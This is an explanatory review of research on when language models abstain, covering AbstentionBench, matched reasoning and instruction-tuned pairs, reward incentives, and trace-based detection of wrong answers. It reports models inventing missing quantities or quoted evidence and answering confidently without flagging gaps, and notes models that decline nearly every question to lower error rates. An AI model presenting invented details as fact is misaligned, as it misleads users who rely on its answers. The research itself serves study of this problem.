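# Why reasoning models abstain less reliably, and whether rebuilding the question from a reasoning trace can detect wrong answers

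## When a model should decline to answer

A language model asked "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" can't determine the correct dose, because it depends on the dog's weight, which the owner left out. A useful reply would ask what the dog weighs. A reply of "100 mg" would be right only if she weighed 20 kg. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses this question to introduce a test of whether models abstain when they can't answer reliably.

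Abstention means declining to give a definite answer, for example by saying "I don't know", naming what is missing or asking for clarification. Language models often answer when they should abstain, and models with extra training in long reasoning seem to do so more often. Kirichenko and colleagues found this when they compared two such models with the ones they were trained from, and *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern. In *Answering the Wrong Question*, Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026) propose a method called Trace Inversion for detecting these cases. It reconstructs the question that a model's written reasoning seems to address, and abstains if that question differs from the user's.

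### What counts as abstention

In practice, the boundary between answering and abstaining is not sharp. Kirichenko and colleagues count a reply as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty or points out what cannot be answered, even if it then answers part of the question. In their survey *Know Your Limits*, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) describe a spectrum, with replies such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." near the middle. They classify a reply that ignores the question or replaces it with another as a failure to follow instructions rather than an abstention, so the 100 mg reply does not count as abstaining.

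Some tests require more than a refusal. *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, includes problems that its makers had rejected because of logical flaws or missing assumptions. A model gets credit for pointing out that the problem has no well-defined answer as written. Invented answers and refusals that don't engage with the mathematics both count as wrong.

Abstention in this sense differs from refusing a harmful request. Instructions for making a poison may be correct, and the reason to withhold them is what someone might do with them. Wen and colleagues treat both as abstention and describe the decision with three functions. The first, a(x), measures how answerable the question x is. The second, c(x, y), measures the model's confidence in its answer y, and the third, h, measures how well the question and answer fit human values. The system abstains fully if any of these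 is zero. Only a and c bear on whether an answer would be right, so Kirichenko and colleagues dropped the safety prompts from one of the datasets they reused.

### Traces, hallucination and confidence

An instruction-tuned model is a language model trained to follow instructions. A reasoning model has had further training, after which it writes out a long chain of reasoning, called the reasoning trace, before its final answer.

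Kirichenko and colleagues took a multiple-choice problem about a ladder sliding down a wall and deleted everything before the final question, including the ladder's length. They print the resulting trace from s1.1, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. In the trace, the model notes several times that the length is missing. It tries 5 metres, a common choice in such exercises, then other lengths, including 6 metres, and works backwards from the answer options. In its final answer, it gives 6√2 metres per second, option B, without mentioning the missing length.

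A hallucination is model output that is presented as fact but supported by neither the question nor the facts. The same researchers gave OLMo 7B, a small instruction-tuned model, a prompt about a college counselor advising Betty and James, and asked which of them wanted to major in a STEM subject. The model answered Betty and quoted as evidence a sentence about her interest in computer science that was not in the prompt.

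Confidence is a number meant to track how likely an answer is to be right. One measure is the probability the model assigns to the whole answer. A model writes in small units of text called tokens and gives each a probability based on everything before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the answer, so two tokens at 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. Other methods are to sample several answers to the same question and measure how much their meanings vary, a measure called semantic entropy, or to ask the model how sure it is. The usual way to make a model abstain is to withhold any answer whose confidence falls below a set threshold. Whether that works depends on why the model should abstain.

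### Kinds of unanswerable question

Kirichenko and colleagues sort the cases where a model should abstain into six kinds. The examples below, except the one about the dog, come from prompts printed in their paper, and some are shortened.

| Kind | Example | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | Nobody has decided yet |
| Missing context | How much prednisone should this dog have, at 5 mg/kg? | The dog's weight |
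| Unclear intent | When did "we" last miss the NCAA tournament? | Which college team the user means |
| False premise | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? | Mark Twain wrote it |
| Subjective | Who is the most innovative contemporary inventor? | The answer depends on whom one asks |
| Outdated | What is this series' current audience score on Rotten Tomatoes? | The score may have moved since the model's training |

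The kinds overlap, and Kirichenko and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete. Questions with missing context or unclear intent are underspecified, meaning that they become answerable once the user supplies the detail. Asking for that detail is usually the best reply. It would not help with a question such as who will host the 2050 Olympics, which no detail from the user would settle.

Outdated questions fit this list poorly because they can be answered. The series has an audience score today that anyone can look up online, but the model hasn't learned it. Gourabathina and colleagues use an otherwise matching list but omit outdated questions, leaving them for future work.

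The table only loosely covers math problems whose conditions contradict one another. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) build such problems from real competition questions. They have a language model plan a contradiction inside a valid solution and then write a new problem statement around it. The new problem reads like the original but has no solution. These problems are closest to questions with a false premise, though spotting the contradiction may take several steps of algebra.

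### No answer, or an answer the model will get wrong

Suppose the owner writes back that the dog weighs 12 kg. The question now has a correct answer, 60 mg, but a weak model may still get it wrong. If it would, it should abstain for that reason, whereas before the owner replied it should have abstained because no answer could have been right. In the notation of Wen and colleagues, a(x) depends only on the question, while c(x, y) also depends on the particular answer.

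The difference matters in practice only if no single signal detects both problems. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested this on five instruction-tuned models of 2 to 14 billion parameters, using equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The questions fell into three groups: those the model answered correctly, answerable ones it got wrong, and unanswerable ones. Wagner scored each signal by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of another. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1.

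Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones at 0.64 to 0.84, depending on the model, but separated answerable from unanswerable questions at only 0.54 to 0.67. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, separated answerable from unanswerable questions at 0.97 to 0.99, but its score hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. On Gemma 2 2B, the average probe scores, in standardised units, were 0.90 for right answers, 0.86 for wrong answers and −0.90 for unanswerable questions. Average confidence for the same groups was 0.77, −0.23 and −0.05, so it set right answers apart but did little to separate wrong answers from unanswerable questions.

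The probe's near-perfect scores overstate how well it works. A classifier that saw only the words of the question reached 0.87, because the unanswerable questions in that dataset come from different sources than the answerable ones and are worded differently. Wagner therefore repeated the test on real questions from Reddit users, half of which rested on a false assumption. The probe's scores fell to between 0.69 and 0.73, and those for confidence fell to between 0.50 and 0.58. The models answered the faulty questions about as fluently as the sound ones. All five models are small by current standards, and Wagner does not claim that the pattern holds for models with 70 billion parameters or more.

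*Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern with simpler measures. It compared semantic entropy with a count of hedge words, such as "perhaps", in the replies of Llama 2 chat models. Semantic entropy was better at catching wrong answers, averaging 0.69 against 0.53 for hedge words. But hedge words were better at catching unanswerable questions, such as "What color iPhone did Einstein prefer?", scoring 0.75 against 0.60. A filter on hedge words caught nearly half of the unanswerable questions while wrongly blocking a tenth of the answerable ones.

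More capable models are not always better at declining to answer. Peng and colleagues tested models on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and on contradictory versions of those problems. Gemini 3 solved 95% of the sound problems but flagged 21% of the contradictory ones, while DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 85% and flagged 40%. On logic puzzles such as mazes, Gemini 3 flagged at least 90% of the impossible cases, so its weakness seems specific to contradictions hidden in mathematical text. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) reports that models also seldom decline problems beyond their ability, even when the prompt encourages them to admit ignorance.

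Judging a detector therefore requires knowing which of the two problems its test contained. Gourabathina and colleagues count abstention as correct whenever the model's answer would have been wrong, whatever the reason. Three of their nine datasets mix unanswerable questions with answerable ones. In the other six, every question has an answer, so the detector's only task is to catch mistakes.

### Recall and precision

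Two figures describe how well a model abstains. Abstention recall is the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains. Abstention precision is the share of its abstentions that fell on such questions. Take an invented test of 100 questions, 40 of them unanswerable:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 answerable questions | 36 | 18 | 6 |
| 40 unanswerable questions | none possible | 16 | 24 |

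If the model should abstain only on the unanswerable questions, its recall is 24 out of 40, or 60%. It abstained 30 times in all, so its precision is 24 out of 30, or 80%. Neither figure is very useful alone. A model that abstained on every question would have a recall of 100% but a precision of only 40% here.

Current models can have high recall but low precision when they abstain. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, each in two versions. One version contained the correct option, the other replaced it with a false one, and both allowed the model to abstain. ChatGPT Astra abstained on 74.1% of the versions without a correct option, the highest recall of the eight, but also on 63.0% of the versions with one. Since there were equal numbers of each version, its precision was about 54%,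 compared with 50% for abstaining at random. Across the eight models, removing the correct option raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. Language models wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic scientist reviewed any of them, so some of the labels may be wrong.

Another problem with reading that 63% as a fault is that Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as false when a correct option was available, even if the model would otherwise have picked a wrong one. Abstaining in those cases is better for the user than a wrong answer.

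Definitions of recall differ on the same issue. Wen and colleagues add wrong answers to answerable questions to the denominator, since the model should have abstained on those too. In the invented test, this makes recall 24 out of 58, or 41%. One can also rerun the model with abstention switched off to see what it would have answered. If four of its six abstentions on answerable questions had prevented wrong answers, those four would count as correct, and precision would rise to 28 out of 30, or 93%. The model should then have abstained on 62 questions: the 40 unanswerable ones, the 18 it got wrong and these four. Recall would be 28 out of 62, or 45%, although the model's replies had not changed.

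## Measuring what reasoning training does to abstention

Two models can differ in size, training data and maker, any of which can change how often they abstain. A fairer test of reasoning training compares a reasoning model with the instruction-tuned model it was built from, because the two share their size, design and most of their training. In the results of Kirichenko and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct has an average abstention recall of 0.66, while the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on it has 0.46. Comparing only OpenAI's reasoning model o1, at 0.66, with the small instruction-tuned OLMo 7B, at 0.54, would wrongly suggest that reasoning training helps.

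Recall here counts only the questions labelled unanswerable, so wrong answers to answerable ones do not affect it.

### The questions in AbstentionBench

AbstentionBench has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, which also contain answerable ones. Kirichenko and colleagues took 17 of the datasets from earlier work, after reviewing a shortlist of 82. They made the other three from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), the mathematics parts of MMLU (a multiple-choice exam) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

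The researchers made questions unanswerable by deleting their context. They used a search pattern to find problems with text before the final question, kept each original as an answerable item, and added a copy with that text removed. In the ladder problem, this removed the ladder's length. One GSM8K problem was reduced to "How many bolts in total does it take?" The trace from s1.1 included the conclusion that this must be about the Golden Gate Bridge, also mentioned the Channel Tunnel and the Three Gorges Dam as possibilities, and ended with the answer 1,000,000.

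The deletion is crude, since few users would ask about bolts with no context and a human reader sees at once that something is missing. Models often abstain on such questions. Llama 3.1 8B, a small instruction-tuned model, did so on 91% of the stripped GSM8K problems. It did worse on the stripped multiple-choice questions, abstaining on 70% in MMLU mathematics and 53% in GPQA, perhaps because it could still choose from the answer options. On MediQ, a set of multiple-choice medical questions from which the researchers had removed all patient information, recall fell to near zero.

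### Two matched pairs

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including two reasoning models and the instruction-tuned models they were trained from. The scores below are averages over the whole benchmark.

| Model | Type | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | Reasoning | 0.81 | 0.46 |
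| Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| s1.1 32B | Reasoning | 0.80 | 0.43 |

Recall fell by 20 percentage points in the first pair and 28 in the second. These average to the 24% drop that Kirichenko and colleagues report, so their figure is in percentage points. In relative terms, recall fell by 30% and 39%.

The extra training raised accuracy in both pairs, as intended. The reasoning models also abstained less than their partners on questions in mathematics and science, the subjects they had trained on most. Their F1 score, which combines recall with precision, fell as well, so a drop in unnecessary abstentions alone does not explain the change.

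Part of the drop may come from how the researchers ran the reasoning models. They allowed up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning, then closed the trace and added the words "Final Answer" before the model continued. These words invite an answer more than a request for clarification, and the instruction-tuned models received no such cue. In the bolts example, the trace breaks off in the middle of a sentence about the Three Gorges Dam, so s1.1 had apparently not finished reasoning when it had to answer.

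Two pairs are also a small sample, but Kirichenko and colleagues found a decline in a third set of models during the last stage of training, which used automatically checked answers.

### More reasoning from the same model

A matched pair of models shows the effect of training. To measure the effect of the reasoning itself, Kirichenko and colleagues varied how long a single model, s1.1, could reason. They cut off its trace after 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens and made it answer. With more tokens, s1.1 solved more of the answerable problems, but its abstention recall did not improve on the stripped GSM8K problems and fell on UMWP, a set of math word problems that other researchers had altered to make them unanswerable.

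DeepSeek's model behaved similarly on GPQA and MMLU mathematics, where a larger budget generally raised accuracy and lowered recall. On the two sets of word problems, it often stopped on its own before 512 tokens, so in those cases a higher limit made no difference.

The results for o1 were mixed. OpenAI lets users set the model's reasoning effort to low, medium or high, without explaining what the setting changes. These are o1's recall scores at each level:

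| Reasoning effort | GPQA | GSM8K | MMLU mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Medium | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| High | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.68 |

On GPQA, recall rose 15 points from low to medium effort, then fell 18 points from medium to high. The other two columns barely change. Some of the swing may be noise, since GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions before any filtering. Still, this is one case where more reasoning went with better abstention, up to medium effort.

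### Doubt in the trace

The scores so far depend only on the final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues also gave the trace, together with the answer, to their automatic judge, a language model that decides whether a reply is an abstention. Recall went up because many traces, like the one about the ladder, contain doubt that is missing from the final answer.

Precision fell, however. The traces also contain doubt about answerable questions, especially in s1.1, whose makers designed it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. A detector that flagged every trace containing doubt would block many correct answers.

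A simpler remedy is to ask the model to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues used a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's question, to tell the model to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient, to ask for clarification when a question was underspecified or rested on a false assumption, and to pick from a list of options only if the question was well specified. Recall rose for both reasoning and instruction-tuned models, with no significant loss of precision. The researchers recommend the prompt as a practical measure but doubt that it improves models' grasp of uncertainty.

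### Six more pairs

In a later study, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues used such a warning from the start. They told every reasoning model that the task might lack necessary information and that, if it did, the model should stop reasoning at once and abstain. They also let the models write up to 10,000 tokens freely, so the result does not depend on a forced ending.

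They tested seven reasoning models from six families. Six of the seven had an instruction-tuned counterpart: two sizes of Qwen3, and one model each from the OLMo, Falcon, Phi and DeepSeek-Llama lines. These models have about 4 to 32 billion parameters. The pairs are matched a little more loosely than in AbstentionBench, because the researchers required only that a model exist in both an instruction-tuned and a reasoning version, not that one be derived from the other.

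Half of the 1,000 test questions came from AbstentionBench. The other half were GSM8K problems and versions of them from the QuestBench dataset, each with one quantity removed. A missing quantity is harder to spot than missing context, and closer to what a user might leave out by accident.

The instruction-tuned models were better at abstaining on unanswerable questions than at answering answerable ones, though this pattern came mainly from four of the six pairs. All the reasoning models were better at answering than at abstaining. Tsvilodub and colleagues describe reasoning models as worse at abstaining, but their statistical test compares the gap between the two skills. That gap would also shift toward answering if reasoning training only improved the answers, so the test alone doesn't show how much abstention declined. The AbstentionBench pairs give a clearer measure of the decline, and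 the six newer pairs make it less likely that the decline was limited to two models or to the forced ending.

On the AbstentionBench questions, the smaller reasoning models' recall also varied with the kind of question, averaging 0.46 on questions that were subjective or had a false premise and 0.69 on the other kinds. A warning about missing information may help less when the question is mistaken rather than incomplete.

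### How long the models reasoned

The reasoning models wrote traces at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. For the four models that Tsvilodub and colleagues later trained further, traces averaged 1,261 tokens on unanswerable questions and 1,055 on answerable ones. Across all seven models, the evidence for a difference was weaker, with an 85% probability that traces were longer on unanswerable questions. The instruction-tuned models' responses showed no clear difference in length between the two kinds of question.

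To find out how the models used the tokens, the researchers split each trace into sentences and had a language model mark those that mentioned missing information. On average, the first such sentence came within about the first quarter of the trace. The models had been told to stop at that point, but they kept reasoning.

This finding shows that the models usually mention the missing information early in the trace, and that they often carry on anyway. It does not show that they had recognised the question as unanswerable by then, because the marking rule counts a sentence that notes a missing number and then proposes to assume one. The prompt had also told the models to check whether the information was sufficient, so an early remark about it is unsurprising.

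### The comparison with people

Tsvilodub and colleagues also gave some of the questions to people. They recruited 126 native English speakers online and excluded those who failed any part of an attention check, which left 83 for the analysis. Each participant saw an example of each kind of question, then worked through six questions from a pool of 24. For each one, they chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", then typed an answer or explained what was missing.

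Participants recognised unanswerable questions well above chance, though they were better at recognising answerable ones. They spent about the same time on both kinds. In mathematics they took slightly longer on the answerable problems, which makes sense if people stop when they notice that something is missing. All the reasoning models were worse at abstaining than the participants.

The comparison somewhat favors people because they had to decide whether each question was answerable before doing anything else, while the models had to raise the problem themselves in a free-form reply. Reading time and token counts are also different measures of effort, and Tsvilodub and colleagues treat the human results only as a reference point.

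People and models also made different mistakes. People who answered an unanswerable question tended to fill in missing details from their own lives. For example, when asked who the prime minister is, they might name their own country's. The models were more likely to estimate a missing number, such as by assuming a typical number of students on a campus and calculating with it.

### Models released in 2026

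All the matched pairs are open models with 70 billion parameters or fewer, well behind the current frontier. In the newest scores, reasoning models differ greatly in how often they abstain. Wilcox and colleagues ran all eight models in their Arctic science test at high reasoning effort. The table gives each model's abstention rate with and without the correct option.

| Model | Correct option present | Correct option removed | Change in points |
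|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | +11.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | +2.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | +6.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | +10.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | +3.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | +2.6 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | +1.9 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | +1.5 |

The three OpenAI models cover the whole range of abstention rates, so neither the maker nor a high effort setting determines how often a model abstains. The last column matters more because it shows whether the model detected that the correct answer was missing. Only the changes for ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were statistically significant after correction for testing eight models.

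AbstentionBench labels its questions only as answerable or unanswerable, as *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out. It has no label for a question that has an answer the model doesn't know. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, covers that case. Each response is graded as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so declining to answer doesn't lower it. The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the total number of incorrect, partly correct and unattempted responses.

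Net scores have risen quickly. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' ranking with 44. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 first with 67 on the current version of the test, which leaves out questions that had become too easy.

A model can have a high net score even if it usually answers when it doesn't know. Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, and its net score of 67 implies that it gets about 12% wrong. It therefore gives a wrong answer, rather than declining, on roughly 57% of the questions it doesn't get right. The same calculation for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, gives about 73% on the older and easier version.

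Gemini 4 Argon, also a reasoning model, has a hallucination rate of only 4% at high effort. When Google released it, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed its gains partly to fewer hallucinations. In spring 2026, the reasoning version of xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. So a reasoning model can be very good at avoiding wrong answers. But a model can also easily lower its rate by declining almost every question. The small model LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on the current leaderboard, at 8%, and in September MiniCPM5-1B, a small model running without reasoning, had the lowest, at 1%.

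### From small open models to the frontier

None of these scores isolates the effect of reasoning training, because there is no matched instruction-tuned model to compare against. For closed models, the nearest substitute is to vary the reasoning effort, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with o1.

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) varied GPT-5.4's reasoning effort in a test of whether models that control robots turn down instructions they can't properly carry out. The model abstained less often when its reasoning effort was raised from none to low, medium and high. The full test used 6,069 image-instruction pairs and also covered five other frontier models. Across all six, the models abstained 41.3% of the time when the object in the instruction was missing from the scene, but only 2.6% of the time when the instruction could refer to more than one object.

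Gemini 4 Carbon, Argon's successor, may show the same effect. An article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Carbon并登顶Artificial Analysis智能指数，Alphabet三季度自由现金流为负* (2026), gave its hallucination rate at launch as 11%. The launch results in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) were for high effort, and the current leaderboard lists Carbon at 4% for medium effort. If both figures come from the same version of the test, more reasoning made the model more likely to give a wrong answer when it failed to find the right one. The extra reasoning may still have been worthwhile, since Carbon at high effort ranked first on AA-Omniscience at launch.

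The finding that generalizes best is therefore fairly narrow. More reasoning does not reliably make a model abstain more, and sometimes makes it abstain less. The 24-point drop should not be applied to current models because it came from two open models that are now old, and how a developer trains a model seems to matter at least as much as whether the model reasons. Tsvilodub and colleagues found small-scale evidence of this when they further trained four reasoning models with rewards that counted a justified abstention as correct. Abstention recall rose on average under each of the three rewards, and the models still reasoned before answering.

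## Finding why a reasoning model answers anyway

A reasoning model may answer a question it should decline for at least three reasons. Its training may have rewarded answers but never abstentions. It may detect a problem with the question and answer anyway. Or it may overestimate its chance of being right. More than one of these can apply to the same model, but each suggests that a detector would find something different in the reasoning trace.

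### A reward that never pays for abstaining

Verifiable-reward training is reinforcement learning in which an automatic check of the final answer determines the reward. In the simplest scheme, a correct answer gets 1 and anything else, including abstaining, gets 0. If the model has a probability p of answering correctly, its average reward for answering is p. For a blind guess among four options, that is 0.25. Because training strengthens whatever gets more reward, it favors guessing over abstaining even at p = 0.01.

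A penalty for wrong answers would change this. If a wrong answer loses w points, answering scores p − w(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above w/(1 + w). With w = 1, as in the net score of AA-Omniscience, answering raises the expected score only if the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

When a question has no correct answer, p is 0, so answering and abstaining both get a reward of 0, which favors neither. Training problems normally do have answers, because an automatic check needs a reference answer. The reward explanation therefore also assumes that the habit of answering carries over from those problems to questions without an answer.

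### Tülu 3, stage by stage

Kirichenko and colleagues ran AbstentionBench on Tülu 3, a series of open models built on Llama 3.1 whose developers published a version from each stage of training. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate example replies. The second, preference optimization, uses pairs of replies in which one is marked as better. The last, verifiable-reward training, uses mathematics and instructions that a program can check.

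| Stage | Accuracy, 8B | Abstention recall, 8B | Accuracy, 70B | Abstention recall, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base model | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| After preference optimization | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| After verifiable-reward training | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

The last training stage lowered recall by 2 points in the smaller model and 1 point in the larger one. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that optimizing for a clear-cut reward makes models worse at handling uncertain questions. These drops are consistent with that, but they are much smaller than the 20- and 28-point drops in their two matched pairs. They may be noise, since the automatic judge agreed with human labels on only 88% of a sample. But this stage also raised accuracy by at most 1 point, so it may have been too light to show what heavier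 training does.

The earlier stages changed recall more. Preference optimization raised it by 10 points at both model sizes. Supervised fine-tuning, which came before any reward for correct answers, sharply lowered recall on questions with missing context, possibly because its examples included few such questions. Some of the gains may be inflated, because Tülu's training data includes part of CoCoNot, a dataset that AbstentionBench draws on.

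DeepSeek's Llama model, from one of the matched pairs, further complicates the reward explanation. DeepSeek made it by distillation, training it to imitate the full R1 model's output. If rewards caused its 20-point drop in recall, they did so indirectly, through R1's text, which trained Llama to answer rather than abstain.

### Training with and without unanswerable problems

A cleaner test is to train the same model twice, changing only the problems. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, did this with four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used about 40,000 competition problems and had OpenAI's o3-mini make some of them unanswerable, for example by deleting a condition or making it vague. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

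Training on the ordinary problems alone nearly eliminated abstention. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of the unanswerable word problems in UMWP before training and 8% afterwards. After training, the other three models declined 1% or less.

Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. The table compares each model after ordinary training and after training on this mix. SelfAware is a set of factual questions, and the table covers only its unanswerable ones. AMC 2023 is a mathematics competition.

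| Model | UMWP declined, ordinary → mixed | SelfAware declined, ordinary → mixed | AMC 2023 accuracy, ordinary → mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 57% → 47% |

The smallest model learned to abstain reliably only when at least 30% of the problems were unanswerable. Accuracy fell most on AMC 2023, which has just 40 problems, and by at most 5 points on GSM8K.

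Whether abstaining is the better choice depends partly on how many of the problems are unanswerable. Let q be the model's estimate of the chance that a problem is unanswerable, and let p be its chance of solving the problem if it is answerable. Answering scores (1 − q)p on average and abstaining scores q, so abstaining scores higher when q is above p/(1 + p). For a problem that the model would solve half the time if it were answerable, the threshold is one third. If only 10% of problems are unanswerable, the model needs some evidence that such a problem is flawed before abstaining becomes the better choice.

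At a ratio of 50%, a model that can't tell the two kinds apart does at least as well by abstaining on everything. Accuracy fell at that ratio, from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The models did well on SelfAware without having seen any unanswerable factual questions in this training, but they may have learned to decline anything outside mathematics. A model that did this would also score 99% on SelfAware, and the tests of accuracy would not reveal it because they were all in mathematics. The training data was also imperfect. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's rewritten problems and judged 87% to be properly unanswerable.

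Still, this is good causal evidence. With the same models, training method and reward rule, changing a tenth of the training problems took three of the four models from almost never abstaining on unanswerable questions to usually abstaining. It doesn't show how much of the decline in abstention in larger reasoning models has the same cause, since their developers may train on different mixes of problems.

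In one of Song and colleagues' examples, the model makes an unsupported assumption of the kind a detector might find. Someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. If the list started at 1, the erased number would be 7, but the altered problem doesn't give a starting point. After ordinary training, the model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. After training on the mix, it noted that the starting point and the length were both unknown and replied "I don't know".

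A question rebuilt from the first trace would probably mention 18 numbers, which the original doesn't, so comparing the two questions could expose the invented detail. But the reward encourages guessing just as much on a difficult question that has an answer. The model can guess in that case without changing the question, so the rebuilt version may match the original even when the answer is wrong.

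### Noticing the flaw and answering anyway

Reasoning models often mention missing information early in the trace but continue anyway. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, argue that the models recognize unanswerable questions but fail to act on this. They gave 1,000 of Song and colleagues' unanswerable problems to five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They instructed the models not to add assumptions and, if a problem lacked information, to reply "I don't know" and explain why.

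Liu and colleagues sorted the responses into three types. In a correct abstention, the model declined to answer or explained why the problem had no answer. In a "hallucinated answer", it made up missing information, such as a $9.99 handling charge that was not in the problem. In "cognitive fixation", it reached the 10,000-token limit without a conclusion. In one such trace, the model kept returning to an undefined operation, ⊗.

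These are the shares on a manually checked test set of 284 unanswerable problems:

| Model | Correct abstention | Invented detail | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 27.8% | 55.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 25.0% | 53.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 36.9% | 25.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 16.6% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 17.9% | 27.8% |

All five models failed more often by reasoning endlessly than by inventing a detail. On 300 much easier unanswerable word problems from UMWP, all five invented details more often. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B invented an answer to 49.7% of these problems and failed to finish only 0.7%. Invented details are more harmful because the user gets a definite answer with no sign that anything is wrong. The user can at least see when a response is unfinished, and some of those traces might have ended in an abstention with a larger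 token budget.

*BARREL* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes similar behavior behind confident wrong answers. It names two patterns, last-minute guessing and second-thought spiraling, and attributes both to overthinking.

### Testing whether the model had noticed

Liu and colleagues interrupted the failed traces partway through and made the model answer immediately. They interrupted the endless traces at the word "wait" and the traces with invented details, which were usually shorter, at paragraph breaks. In more than half of the endless traces, the model could abstain correctly at one of these points. It could also do so in a notable share of the traces with invented details, and larger models could do so more often.

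They also asked the models at each stop to explain why the question was unanswerable, and the models often gave the correct reason. This is weaker evidence because the request reveals that the question has no answer.

Asking for an immediate answer avoids that problem, but a model that says "I don't know" halfway through a hard calculation may just not have finished. This seems to happen on answerable problems. When Liu and colleagues used such interim replies to trigger their intervention, accuracy on answerable problems from the same source fell in all five models, by 0.7 to 6 points.

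They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers like the one in Wagner's study, on the models' activations from the traces of 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. They averaged each probe's output over all the tokens up to a given point. Accuracy rose steadily during the reasoning and exceeded 80% by the end for most models. Over complete traces, AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.94 on the test set and between 0.87 and 0.97 on UMWP, which was not in the training data.

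These scores are less likely than the results of Wagner's first test to reflect differences between sources, because the unanswerable problems are edited versions of the answerable ones. But by the end of a trace, the model may have written that the problem lacks information. A probe could then be detecting those statements, so its accuracy doesn't show that the model's activations contain information beyond what it has written. Comparing the probe with a classifier given only the text of the trace would help show whether they do.

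Another measurement suggests that the recognition was often weak. Liu and colleagues calculated the model's confidence in the reply "I don't know" at the stopping points as the geometric mean of the reply's token probabilities. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 would score about 0.85. Confidence was lower, and "I don't know" came up less often, in both kinds of failed trace than in traces that ended in a correct abstention.

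This makes the paper's titular claim that the models err knowingly look too strong. A model may suspect a gap in the question, then find an assumption that makes the problem solvable and conclude that the question meant it. Students do the same with badly worded exercises. The model would still be wrong to answer without stating the assumption, but it would not be ignoring a firm conclusion that the question had a gap.

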